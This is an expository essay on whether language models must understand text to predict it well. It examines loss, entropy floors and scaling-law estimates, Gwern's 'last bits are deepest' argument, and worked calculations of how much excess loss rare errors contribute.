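# Does Predicting the Next Word Require Understanding? The Argument from the Last Bits of Loss

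## Next-token prediction, loss and its floor

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it position by position until it puts more probability on what the writer wrote. People disagree about whether a program built this way must come to understand what the text is about. One argument that understanding is necessary relies on the arithmetic of the training score. The arithmetic is simple, but one of its quantities is hard to measure.

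### Tokens and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into pieces. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In their collection of web pages, words averaged 1.4 tokens and tokens averaged 4.3 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) report 4 to 5 characters per token for newer models, depending on the model and the text.

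*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the example context "The food was". Given this context, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to 1. "Delicious", "expensive" and "bland" get sizeable probabilities, while "giraffe" gets almost zero. These probabilities are the model's whole output. When a chatbot writes, a separate step picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

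The penalty at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −log₂ 0.5, which is 1 bit. If it gave the right token at the next position only 0.05, the penalty there is −log₂ 0.05, about 4.3 bits. The loss is the average over the two positions, about 2.7 bits per token. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a probability of 0.001 for the right token gives a penalty of about 10 bits, and a probability of zero gives an infinite one. The penalty at a position doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

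Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. A model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each batch of text, the training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and how steeply the loss would fall. It moves all the parameters a small step that way and goes on to the next batch. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the objective as this loss averaged over all positions in the context. The objective contains no term for grammar, facts or reasoning. As Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, the corpus is often so large that a model is trained on each passage only once or a few times. Its loss on new text from the same source then ends up almost equal to its training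 loss.

### The part of the loss that no predictor can remove

Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, because writers have choices. Suppose that after "The food was" people write "delicious" half the time, "expensive" a quarter of the time and "bland" a quarter of the time. A predictor with exactly those probabilities has a loss of 1 bit when the word is "delicious" and 2 bits otherwise, or 1.5 bits on average. That average is the entropy of the next word. A model that swaps the probabilities of "delicious" and "bland" has an average loss of 1.75 bits. This average is called cross-entropy, because the words come from one distribution and the predicted probabilities from another. The extra 0.25 bits are the excess loss, which a better predictor could remove.

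In general, write p(w) for the true probability of the word w in a given context and q(w) for the model's. Then

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

or, in words, loss = entropy + excess loss. Statisticians know the last sum as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the truth.

The excess can never be negative. For any positive number x, the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Substituting q(w)/p(w) for x, multiplying by p(w) and summing over the words that can occur shows that minus the excess is at most Σ q(w) − 1, which is zero or less. The excess equals zero only if q(w) = p(w) for every word, so the true distribution is the only optimum. Saunshi and colleagues state the result for every context that can occur in the corpus, since the loss does not constrain predictions for contexts that never occur. They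 add that no real model can be expected to reach the optimum, because its data, training procedure and mathematical form all limit it.

Nobody can measure the excess from a corpus alone. Suppose a novel has a visitor arrive on "Tuesday", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 4.3 bits. If nothing earlier in the book fixes the day, the best available probability is about one in seven, for a loss of 2.8 bits, so only 1.5 bits were avoidable. If a letter forty pages earlier set the visit for Tuesday, nearly all 4.3 bits were avoidable. The word in the corpus is the same in both cases. Counting how often each continuation follows a given context does not help either, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, and a long one rarely appears twice. Arora and Goyal conclude that splitting the loss on a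 word into entropy and excess requires knowledge from outside the corpus, which in their view means asking people.

We can't tell from a model's own confidence how far its loss is above the floor, because even a well-calibrated model can be far above it. A model is calibrated if tokens to which it gives 70% probability come next 70% of the time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that 45 public models were close to this, since correcting their calibration lowered their loss by less than 0.34%. But the paper also gives the example of a predictor that ignores the context and always reports the overall frequency of each word. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses none of the information in the context.

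The floor, which is the entropy of the next token, also falls as the context grows, because more context can only help an ideal predictor. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on a large collection of web text and found the loss still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context. On poetry, the loss did seem to level off. Each measurement gives only an upper bound on the floor, because a model's loss is the floor plus some excess. The web-text curves are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character goes to zero as the context grows without limit, although the decline is much slower than short texts would suggest.

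### Perplexity and units

Many papers use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Others report perplexity, which expresses the same information as 2 raised to the loss in bits, or e raised to the loss in nats. The two-token example above has a perplexity of about 6.3, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 6.3 equally likely tokens.

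Loss per token is a misleading way to compare models that split text into tokens of different lengths, because a longer token contains more text to predict. Loss per character avoids this problem. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives a fitted limiting loss of 2.40 nats per token for the open model OLMo on web text. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 3.46 bits per token, and dividing again by OLMo's average of 4.79 characters per token gives 0.72 bits per character. On the same text, Meta's Llama has a lower limit per token than OLMo, at 2.35 nats, but a worse one per character, at 0.76 bits.

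The accuracy of converting nats per token to bits per character depends on the number of characters per token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token and assumes 3 to 4 characters per token, which gives about 1 bit per character, in line with Claude Shannon's estimate from people's guesses at printed English. At OLMo's 4.79 characters per token, the same loss would be 0.77 bits per character.

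### Scaling laws and the estimated constant

Extrapolation might locate the floor if counting cannot. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used version, which had no floor. Loss was a pure power of model size, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied it by 0.95. They knew this could not continue indefinitely, because language has entropy above zero, and they made a rough guess of 1.7 nats per token for that entropy from the point where two of their trends met. Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted a constant plus a power law to models of images, video and mathematics. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power-law term as the KL divergence, but wrote that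 no meaningful estimate of the constant was yet possible for language.

The form now standard comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at the company DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text". This assumes that an unlimited model of this type, with unlimited data, would predict text as well as any predictor could. If models of this type missed some regularity at every size, E would include the resulting loss and would be higher than the true floor.

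With the published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, a tenfold increase in both N and D roughly halves the excess. The total loss barely changes, because most of it is E. Henighan and colleagues warned against dismissing such small gains, though their evidence came from images, not text. When they retrained image models to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with size even where the original loss had almost flattened, and they suggested that significant meaning may lie in the "last few bits".

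Arora and Goyal give E as 1.61 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, but the appendix by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 1.69. The other four numbers that Arora and Goyal quote match that appendix exactly, so 1.61 looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect their theory, which uses only the shape of the law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82 instead of 1.69, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit.

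The gap of 0.13 nats between the two estimates of the floor makes a large difference to the excess, the removable part of the loss. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and training, the original formula with its unrounded constants gives an excess of 0.23 nats per token in a loss of 1.92. The corrected formula gives an excess of 0.16 in a loss of 1.97, which is nearly a third less excess for the same model.

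Other work suggests that the uncertainty is wider than that standard error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) shifted all the parameter counts by a fixed amount as a stress test, and E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90, although it hardly changed under three plausible readings of the real counts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At scales far beyond the data, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Leaving the constant out does not solve the problem, because it changes the fitted exponent, by nearly a factor of two for six models in the open Pythia series (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026).

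In the newest estimate, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web text from August 2026, which is unlikely to be in the training data of the models they tested. They estimated the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. A byte is one character in plain English text, so this is about 0.46 bits per character, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. At 4 to 5 characters per token, the two Chinchilla constants give 0.49 to 0.66 bits per character. These figures need not conflict, because the texts differ, but the floor is too uncertain to quote to three digits.

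If two models predict the same text from the same context, the floor E is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one model's loss from the other's. The difference in loss therefore equals the difference in excess loss, whatever the value of E.

### Base models and later training

Everything so far concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text. For the systems that people use, developers usually then train the model to follow instructions, to give answers that people prefer, and to earn rewards for solving problems or completing tasks. A model can improve at these objectives while getting worse at predicting an ordinary web page. Arora and Goyal remark that the shift towards AI agents has also changed the training text, which is now a curated mixture that can include code, mathematical reasoning and synthetic material.

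When a deployed chatbot explains a joke or proves a theorem, its skill may come from next-token prediction, from later training stages, or from both. A claim about what low loss requires of a model therefore needs evidence from base models or from experiments that separate the two sources.

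## The argument and its five premises

The fullest statement of the argument is in Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an online essay prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. To explain why prediction should produce such abilities, Gwern starts from the observation that people's writing constantly relies on logic, causality, history and the persistence of objects, mostly without spelling them out. A model can predict the easy parts of a text from simple word statistics, but Gwern argues that it needs understanding to correct the errors that remain.

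### From letter frequencies to human-sounding text

Gwern follows a model through training and gives a rough loss for each stage, in bits per character. At the start, the model spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible values of a byte, so its loss is log₂ 256, or 8 bits. It soon learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes every five characters or so, which brings the loss down to about 5 bits. The output is still gibberish, and the drop happens so fast that someone who only occasionally looks at the output can miss it.

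Learning which words exist takes longer, because there are many thousands and most are rare. Once the model knows a word, it can predict the second half from the first. After it has also learned punctuation, plurals and possessives, its loss falls to 3 to 4 bits. The model then learns which words tend to occur together. If "Jefferson" has just appeared, it should put some probability on a "W", and if the "W" comes, nearly all its probability on "ashington". Associations like this bring the loss to a little under 3 bits.

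After that, the model has to learn how words combine. It learns what "after" implies about the next name from many passages like "Jefferson was President after". At about 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense, but it may still write that Washington was President after Jefferson.

From here on, the gains are small. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random for a woman named Janelle makes a mistake that no reader would miss, yet Gwern calculates that correcting it would reduce the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. At a loss of between 1 and 2 bits per character, the output sounds human for a few sentences, but then the model describes a living person as dead ten sentences later or loses track of an argument. Gwern estimates that errors like these add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. His figure for human performance is about 0.7 bits per character.

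Nobody measured this sequence on a single model. Gwern says in a footnote that the numbers are inexact illustrations, based on experience with small networks that predicted one character at a time. A model that predicts tokens has common words in its vocabulary from the start, so it skips much of the spelling stage. The argument relies much more on the order of the stages than on the figures.

### What the remaining errors have in common

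Gwern gives examples of errors that could account for the remaining gap of more than 0.4 bits between models and people. A model predicts that ice cream put in a freezer will "melt". It is inconsistent about whether a person is alive or dead. It picks a word that doesn't move an essay towards its conclusion. It can't follow a scene in which a dozen people at a dinner scheme for power as they talk.

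In each case, the simpler methods from the earlier stages give the wrong answer or none. "Ice cream" and "melt" often occur together, so a model that relies on association predicts melting even when the cold prevents it. Nearby words may not indicate a death mentioned once, pages earlier. What a schemer says at dinner depends on what that person wants and thinks the others know, and a model cannot have memorized a new scene. Gwern concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

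Critics of AI often say that only real generalization and reasoning can handle the endless variety of rare situations that a self-driving car or a language program will meet. Gwern replies that if they are right, a model that does handle these situations must be generalizing and reasoning. This is a good reply to someone who holds the critics' view, but not to someone who thinks a big enough collection of tricks could cover the rare cases too.

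### Why the last bits might be the deepest

Gwern sums up the claim as "the last bits are deepest," meaning that the final, smallest reductions in loss require the most of what we think of as intelligence. The essay supports this with an analogy to human behavior. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it and walk down thousands of steps without falling, and actions like these make up most of what people do. People differ in the rare choices, where they get little practice and sometimes no feedback. One bad decision among millions can send someone to prison, so two people can be almost equal in the average quality of their decisions and still have very different lives.

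The analogy makes it plausible that a tiny difference in an average can matter a great deal. But it doesn't show that a language model's last errors are of the important kind. Some of them could be about trivial details, such as the name of a pet in a blog post.

Gwern quotes a forerunner of the idea from *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), in which Collobert and colleagues compared published estimates of how well people and programs predict English. People who gambled on the next letter in an experiment had scored 1.25 bits per character, and a program that relied on counts of short character sequences had scored 1.46. Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2-bit difference.

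Gwern quotes only as far as the question, but Collobert and colleagues went on to express doubt. They wrote that the most frequent phrases largely determine the value of the loss, while a learner of syntax needs rare but correct phrases just as much as common ones. They also warned that measuring such small differences reliably might require prohibitively large amounts of text.

So they stopped predicting probabilities. They took short windows of words from Wikipedia, eleven words long in the main version, and made copies with the middle word swapped for another. They then trained a network to score the real phrase higher than the altered copy. Once the real phrase scored higher by a fixed margin, the penalty was zero, so further improving the score on a common phrase had no benefit. After about four weeks of training, the words closest to "France" in the network's internal representation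 included "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany".

Because rare phrases hardly move the average loss, Collobert and colleagues changed the objective. Gwern starts from the same fact but would keep the objective and add far more text and computing power. GPT-3 showed that the plain objective could produce abilities that few people had expected of it, which supports Gwern's approach. Still, two models can differ in something important while the difference in their average loss is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

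### The last page of a detective novel

The best-known illustration comes from Ilya Sutskever (2023), then chief scientist of OpenAI, in a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA the day after GPT-4's release. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that as a model gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

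Gwern's errors are scattered over millions of pages, while Sutskever's example puts the whole difficulty into one word, which the author has tried to make hard to guess without following the whole plot. Understanding is also a matter of degree in this example. The penalty for the name is 3 bits with eight equally likely suspects, but only 1 bit for a reader who has followed the clues well enough to narrow the list to two. Sutskever made this softer version of the point in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview recorded before the talk with Huang, where he said a very good predictor might get down to two or three names. In the interview, he called the link between prediction and understanding intuitive. He said understanding is a "nebulous" concept, while anyone can measure how well a network predicts the next word and then work on improving it.

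The example rests on Sutskever's view of text, which he described to Huang as "a projection of the world". He said that a network learns about people, their motives and their situations from text, in finer detail as its predictions improve. For example, networks that have only processed text still place red closer to orange than to blue. Facts about how things look get into writing slowly, he said, but there is a lot of writing.

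He could also cite an experiment from years earlier, in which researchers at OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews (82 million of them, according to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis). They found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though they hadn't trained the network to detect this. Angry and happy customers choose different words, so tracking sentiment improves the predictions.

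In this case, prediction did produce an internal record of something about the writer. But it is weak evidence about the last bits, because mood affects word choice throughout a review, so a network can use it to lower its loss long before the loss nears the floor. Sutskever himself was cautious about the harder cases, saying that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet at the level of its other abilities and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

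### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Gwern used human performance as the benchmark, which suggests a natural limit. People wrote the text, so perhaps predicting it perfectly takes no more intelligence than people have. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Sutskever, who disagreed. The most direct reply is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. It argues that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whoever wrote the text.

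Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Someone can write the line "3233, 53, 61" by choosing 53 and 61 and multiplying them, but a predictor has to factor 3233 to predict the rest of the line. He grants that GPT obviously won't manage this for large primes. But writing the line stays easy however large the primes are, while predicting it gets much harder.

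The example also shows that some of the loss above the floor is avoidable only in a mathematical sense, and no machine that anyone could build would remove it. A product of two primes determines its factors, so their entropy given the product is zero, even when the number is far too large for any available computer to factor.

Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. News reports describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen, and the results section of a scientific paper contains what the researchers had to run an experiment to find out. An author may spend days on a passage, while the model gets a fixed number of computing steps for each token. Yudkowsky also points out that a model trained on human text learns to predict the mistakes people make, which is different from being prone to them. This complicates Gwern's remark that for a language model the truth is whatever "keeps on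 predicting well", because where writers are reliably wrong, the best prediction is their error.

Yudkowsky then called it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are training on a harder task than being a human. Readers objected in the comments. One wrote that human brains also predict, and that perfectly predicting the signals that reach the retina is just as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. The comparison makes sense only if we say how well each task has to be done. Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting a narrower argument, that models trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text, and he agreed that the broader reading of his claim was false. The objection doesn't undermine his rebuttal, because a model that predicts as well as a person could still lower its loss by predicting better.

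Another commenter saw little point in the exercise because, although a perfect predictor would have to be very smart, there was "literally no reason to think" that existing designs could get that good with a realistic model size and amount of data. A third, following the AI researcher Yann LeCun, distinguished predicting from writing. Loss measures predictions on text that people wrote, but a model that writes has to continue from its own words. If it wrongly reports the capture of a queen in a chess commentary, it may carry on as if the queen were gone. The commenter inferred that even a model with superhuman prediction might not be able to write at length without drifting into nonsense. Others replied that a person who makes such a slip can notice and correct it, and that a model may be able to do the same.

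### The five premises

Taken together, these writers' claims amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Some words in ordinary text depend on causes, minds, abstract rules or the state of people and things.
2. A predictor that does not represent these things pays extra loss at those words, and no cheaper method removes all of it.
3. Models learn frequent and shallow regularities first, so the excess loss that remains late in training comes largely from words that depend on causes, minds, rules and states.
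4. The training of real models goes far enough to remove this loss, and does so by finding general solutions and not only shortcuts.
5. A system that predicts such words as well as possible thereby understands what the text is about.

A shortcut is a regularity, such as "ice cream melts", that predicts well on most training text without capturing what produces that text. It fails when the text departs from the regularity.

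The freezer and detective examples make the first premise hard to deny. The second premise contains two claims. One, that a predictor without the relevant knowledge has a higher loss, follows from the mathematics of the loss. If two passages are identical except that the ice cream goes into a freezer in one and onto a sunny windowsill in the other, people will continue them differently. Excess loss is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so a model with no excess loss must continue them differently too.

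Showing that no simpler method would work is much harder. A reader can guess the murderer from the habits of the genre, or from a review that gave away the ending. In principle, a giant table with the right probabilities for every possible context would reach the floor without representing anything about ice cream, but real text has far too many possible contexts for such a table to exist. A mixture of partial tables and rules of thumb is possible, though, and the question is how close to the floor it could get.

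The fifth premise connects prediction to understanding, a word that people use in different ways. Gwern defends it by asking how we could say that a model doesn't truly understand if it predicted every string as well as you could, whether in a conversation or a mathematics lesson. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience of the world, or a certain kind of inner process, will answer that good prediction doesn't establish understanding.

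### An ideal predictor and a trained one

Three of the premises concern what a perfect predictor must be like. If some words depend on causes and minds, if no simpler method predicts those words fully, and if predicting them as well as possible is understanding, then a perfect predictor understands. This conclusion follows from these premises alone, so no training run could refute it, but it also provides no evidence about whether ChatGPT understands.

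The other two premises, on the order of learning and on how far training goes, connect the perfect predictor to real models. Low loss isn't enough to connect them, because the errors on Gwern's list are so rare that a model could make every one of them and still have an average loss very close to the floor. To conclude that a real model has learned about freezers and schemers, we need to know which errors training has removed and how.

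Gwern was aware of this gap, and wrote that the reasoning was "logically impeccable" but had never seemed convincing because it felt too much like a magic trick. Computer science has many methods that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and prediction might have been another. Logical reasoning might leave a signal so faint in ordinary writing that learning it would take more text than exists. Models might be too small to learn anything beyond surface patterns, or have a design that can't handle abstraction at any size. Or a model might keep improving indefinitely by storing more facts and phrases, without ever learning to reason.

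GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that the approach worked after all. The essay reports that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits (the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10), while the second comes from a formula that gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps Gwern's case, since a smaller improvement in prediction came with the same new abilities. But Gwern admitted that nobody had made a numerical prediction of when those abilities would appear, or could say what the next drop in loss would bring.

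The worry about surface facts has held up best. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay on training large models, agrees with Gwern that models learn common patterns first and then increasingly rare ones. This continues until the model runs out of capacity or new data, or until the training signal is so faint that the model forgets as fast as it learns. The essay also agrees that a model can't cheat on the objective itself, because only better predictions lower the loss, although the model can still get them by memorizing.

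The disagreement is over what the rare patterns are. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a model trained on a raw crawl of the web will learn forum styles, celebrity gossip and news before any nontrivial mathematics. It learns mathematics late because the web contains little of it, and developers can make this happen earlier by choosing different text. How difficult a text is for people is also a poor guide to a model's loss on it. Good models often have lower loss on challenging mathematics than on random web pages, because a proof's structure makes its text easier to predict, while a blogger may change the subject for no reason or mention a friend by name.

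The essay's author describes much of this as tacit knowledge from training models, so it is informed opinion, not measurement. If it is right, the last things a model learns need not be the deepest. A model trained on a corpus full of gossip can still have a lot of shallow material to learn when, on Gwern's account, only the deep material should remain. Low loss on mathematics may partly reflect a low floor, so it doesn't show that the model has mastered the subject.

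In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern raised a further difficulty. Even GPT-2 appears to be better than people at predicting the next token, yet it does far worse than they do on most other tasks. By the standard of the 2020 essay, it would be hard to say that a model that predicted text as well as a person lacked understanding. Gwern wrote that something "is clearly missing" from the simple story. People seem to predict better where a token matters more, but Gwern did not know why or how they do it.

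## What a rare error costs in bits

According to the second premise, a predictor that doesn't represent causes, minds, rules and states has extra loss on the words that depend on them. We can calculate this extra loss for any particular case with simple arithmetic.

### One guess for two situations

Suppose a memoir has reached the words "My grandfather" and the next word will be "is" or "was". Writers choose "is" 90% of the time if the grandfather is alive in the earlier pages, and "was" 90% of the time if he has died. Suppose also that the two cases are equally common.

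A predictor that can tell the two cases apart uses the right percentages each time, and its loss is the entropy of a 90–10 choice, about 0.47 bits. One that can't has to give the same probabilities in both cases, and since "is" and "was" are equally common overall, its best choice is 50–50, for a loss of 1 bit. The difference is 0.53 bits each time one of these cases comes up.

The same reasoning works for any two equally common histories. Write p and q for the true distributions of the next word after each, and m for their average, (p + q)/2. If the predictor gives the distribution r after both, its average loss is

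−½ Σ p(w) log r(w) − ½ Σ q(w) log r(w) = −Σ m(w) log r(w)

This is the cross-entropy of r when the truth is m, so it is lowest when r = m, where it equals H(m), the entropy of m. The floor is the average of the two separate entropies. The smallest possible excess is therefore

JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Statisticians call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if p and q are the same and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if they have no words in common. It also equals the average information the next word gives about which history came before it. Ignoring a fact about the grandfather adds no loss if that fact never affects a later word.

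Real histories are rarely equally common. *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck* (Slonim and Tishby, 1999) gives the general formula, in which m, the two entropies and the resulting excess all depend on how often each situation occurs. If the grandfather is dead in only one history out of ten, the excess falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits per case. If he is dead in one out of a hundred, it falls to 0.025 bits, because a predictor that always expects a living grandfather is nearly always right. The excess is still about 2.4 bits on average in the cases where he is dead, but those cases are too rare to raise the overall average much. Gwern's example of ice cream in the freezer is a rare case of this kind.

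Slonim and Tishby used the formula to group words by what they reveal about the online discussion group they came from. At each step, they merged the two clusters whose merger lost the least information. With two discussion groups on similar topics, they reduced 5,765 words to 50 clusters and lost about 0.1% of the information. Six clusters still kept about 90%. With twenty discussion groups to tell apart, 50 clusters kept only about 70%. A predictor can ignore many distinctions with little loss if they are the right ones, but it can ignore fewer when there is more to predict, and a language model has to predict a whole vocabulary.

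### From one error to a whole corpus

If a case like the grandfather's comes up once in 5,000 characters, or every two or three pages, its 0.53 bits add about 0.0001 bits per character to the loss. This is close to the figure in *The Scaling Hypothesis* for errors such as confusing the living with the dead. Gwern's figure for pronouns, just under 0.02 bits, is far larger, but it is consistent with averaging the loss over a single sentence. Guessing "he" or "she" at random adds 1 bit when the right word is certain. Gwern's sentence about Janelle and her ice cream is 73 characters long, so that bit averages 0.014 bits per character. If such a pronoun came up only once in 5,000 characters, the average would be 0.0002.

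The total over a training corpus is much larger. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. At 4.5 characters per token, that is about 150 trillion characters. If all of it were ordinary prose, the grandfather case would come up 30 billion times, and a model that never learned the distinction would have about 16 billion bits of extra loss.

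If we used the model to compress its own training text, each bit of loss would add about one bit to the compressed file, so failing to keep track of who has died would add 2 gigabytes. A rule for keeping track of who has died should take up far less space than that. Since a single rule covers billions of cases, we have good reason to expect it to be worth learning. But training lowers the average loss per token, and the rule would reduce that average by less than a thousandth of a bit.

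Most simple methods fall somewhere between a predictor that always knows whether the grandfather is alive and one that never does. Suppose a predictor only looks for words like "late" and "funeral" nearby, and that this gives the right answer 95% of the time for both the living and the dead. Its best prediction is then 86–14, and its excess is 0.12 bits per case. The shortcut removes nearly four-fifths of the excess of the predictor that never knows. The remainder is about 0.00002 bits per character, and only this remainder pushes training to replace the shortcut with something better.

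The calculation supports the second premise as worded, because the shortcut leaves some excess loss. But it compares only a predictor's output probabilities. If those probabilities differ correctly between the two situations, the predictor has distinguished the situations, and we can't tell from the loss alone whether it did so by following the story or by combining many cues.

### From excess loss to wrong answers

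Arora and Goyal try to connect excess loss to misunderstanding in general. They start from a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group. Readers choose the councilmen because they know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen don't want violence. If we change "feared" to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators.

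To test a model, we can add the question "Who feared violence?" and offer the two groups as answers. A person is certain of the answer, so the answer's entropy is zero. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50%, as language models roughly did around 2016, has a loss of 1 bit, all of it in excess of the entropy.

Ordinary text doesn't come with such questions, so misreading "they" raises the loss only if it worsens the predictions of nearby words, which might come in a sentence about how the councilmen had dealt with an earlier riot. Arora and Goyal therefore make a Cloze Sufficiency Assumption, which is that suitable cloze questions exist for which a model's average loss stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary text. The questions can be different for each model, so they can target its weaknesses.

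This is a strong assumption, because some excess loss surely comes from misjudging a blogger's favorite adjectives or the layout of a web page, which have little to do with what most people call comprehension. Anyone who accepts the assumption has already accepted much of the second premise.

Arora and Goyal support it with their Theorem 3. If a model's excess loss at some position is ε nats, there is a question with two possible answers that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). The question is which of two lists contains the next word. List A contains every word to which people give a higher probability than the model does, and list B contains all other words. No other way of dividing the vocabulary produces a larger gap between the model's probabilities and people's. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this gap to √(ε/2), so the published bound, which is twice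 as large, holds.

They admit that such questions are fairly artificial, because choosing between two lists of thousands of words is not much like working out who feared violence.

The square root also makes the bound weak. Under the corrected scaling law, DeepMind's Chinchilla has an excess of about 0.16 nats per token. The published bound, √(2ε), is then 0.57, which would allow a model to do worse than a coin flip. The tighter form gives 0.28. For the published bound to guarantee an error rate below 1%, the excess would have to fall below 0.00005 nats per token.

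Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks that people give a model after training. They treat classification as a way of completing a sentence. To find out whether a film review is positive, for instance, add "This movie is" to the end and compare the probabilities of words like "good" and "boring". For a model whose loss is within ε of the floor, they show that

loss on the task ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

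Here τ is the task loss that would remain if the model's probabilities were exactly right. B limits the weight that the classifier can put on any one word. It can be small if the words that indicate the class are likely to come next, which may be why adding a prompt helps. The last quantity, γ, is 1 if the task's texts have the same distribution as the training text, and close to zero if they make up only a tiny part of it.

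The approach worked fairly well in experiments with a small version of GPT-2. A simple classifier using the model's probabilities for about 30 chosen tokens correctly labeled 83% of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and 85% when a prompt was added. Retraining the whole model for the task raised these figures to 91% and 92%. Good prediction clearly helps with this task, but opinions about films are common on the web, so γ is less of an obstacle here than it would be for a rare kind of text.

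A model can also be useful for a task while its loss on that task is still high. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that cross-entropy can be a poor guide to performance after later training, and proposes measuring coverage instead, meaning how much probability a base model gives to good responses. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, and later training can then reinforce the successful attempt. So low loss on rare problems isn't necessary for eventual skill at them, whereas the argument from the last bits depends on low loss being sufficient.

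### Why a low average guarantees little about rare cases

The formula by Saunshi and colleagues includes γ because the loss is an average. They note that if a task's texts make up 0.001 of the corpus, a model could have an excess loss of 1,000ε on those texts and zero everywhere else.

To see why, let f be the fraction of tokens that belong to some situation, and let e be the average excess on those tokens. The situation contributes f × e to the overall excess ε. Excess on the other tokens can't be negative, so f × e is at most ε, and therefore

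e ≤ ε/f

For the grandfather case, one occurrence in 5,000 characters means about one in 1,100 tokens, so f is 0.0009. Chinchilla's estimated excess is 0.16 nats, or 0.23 bits, and dividing by f gives a limit of about 250 bits per case. A model that can't tell the living from the dead at all has an excess of only 0.53 bits per case, so the limit doesn't rule it out. In general, confusing two situations adds at most about one bit, so a low average doesn't constrain how a model handles a rare situation until ε is below roughly f.

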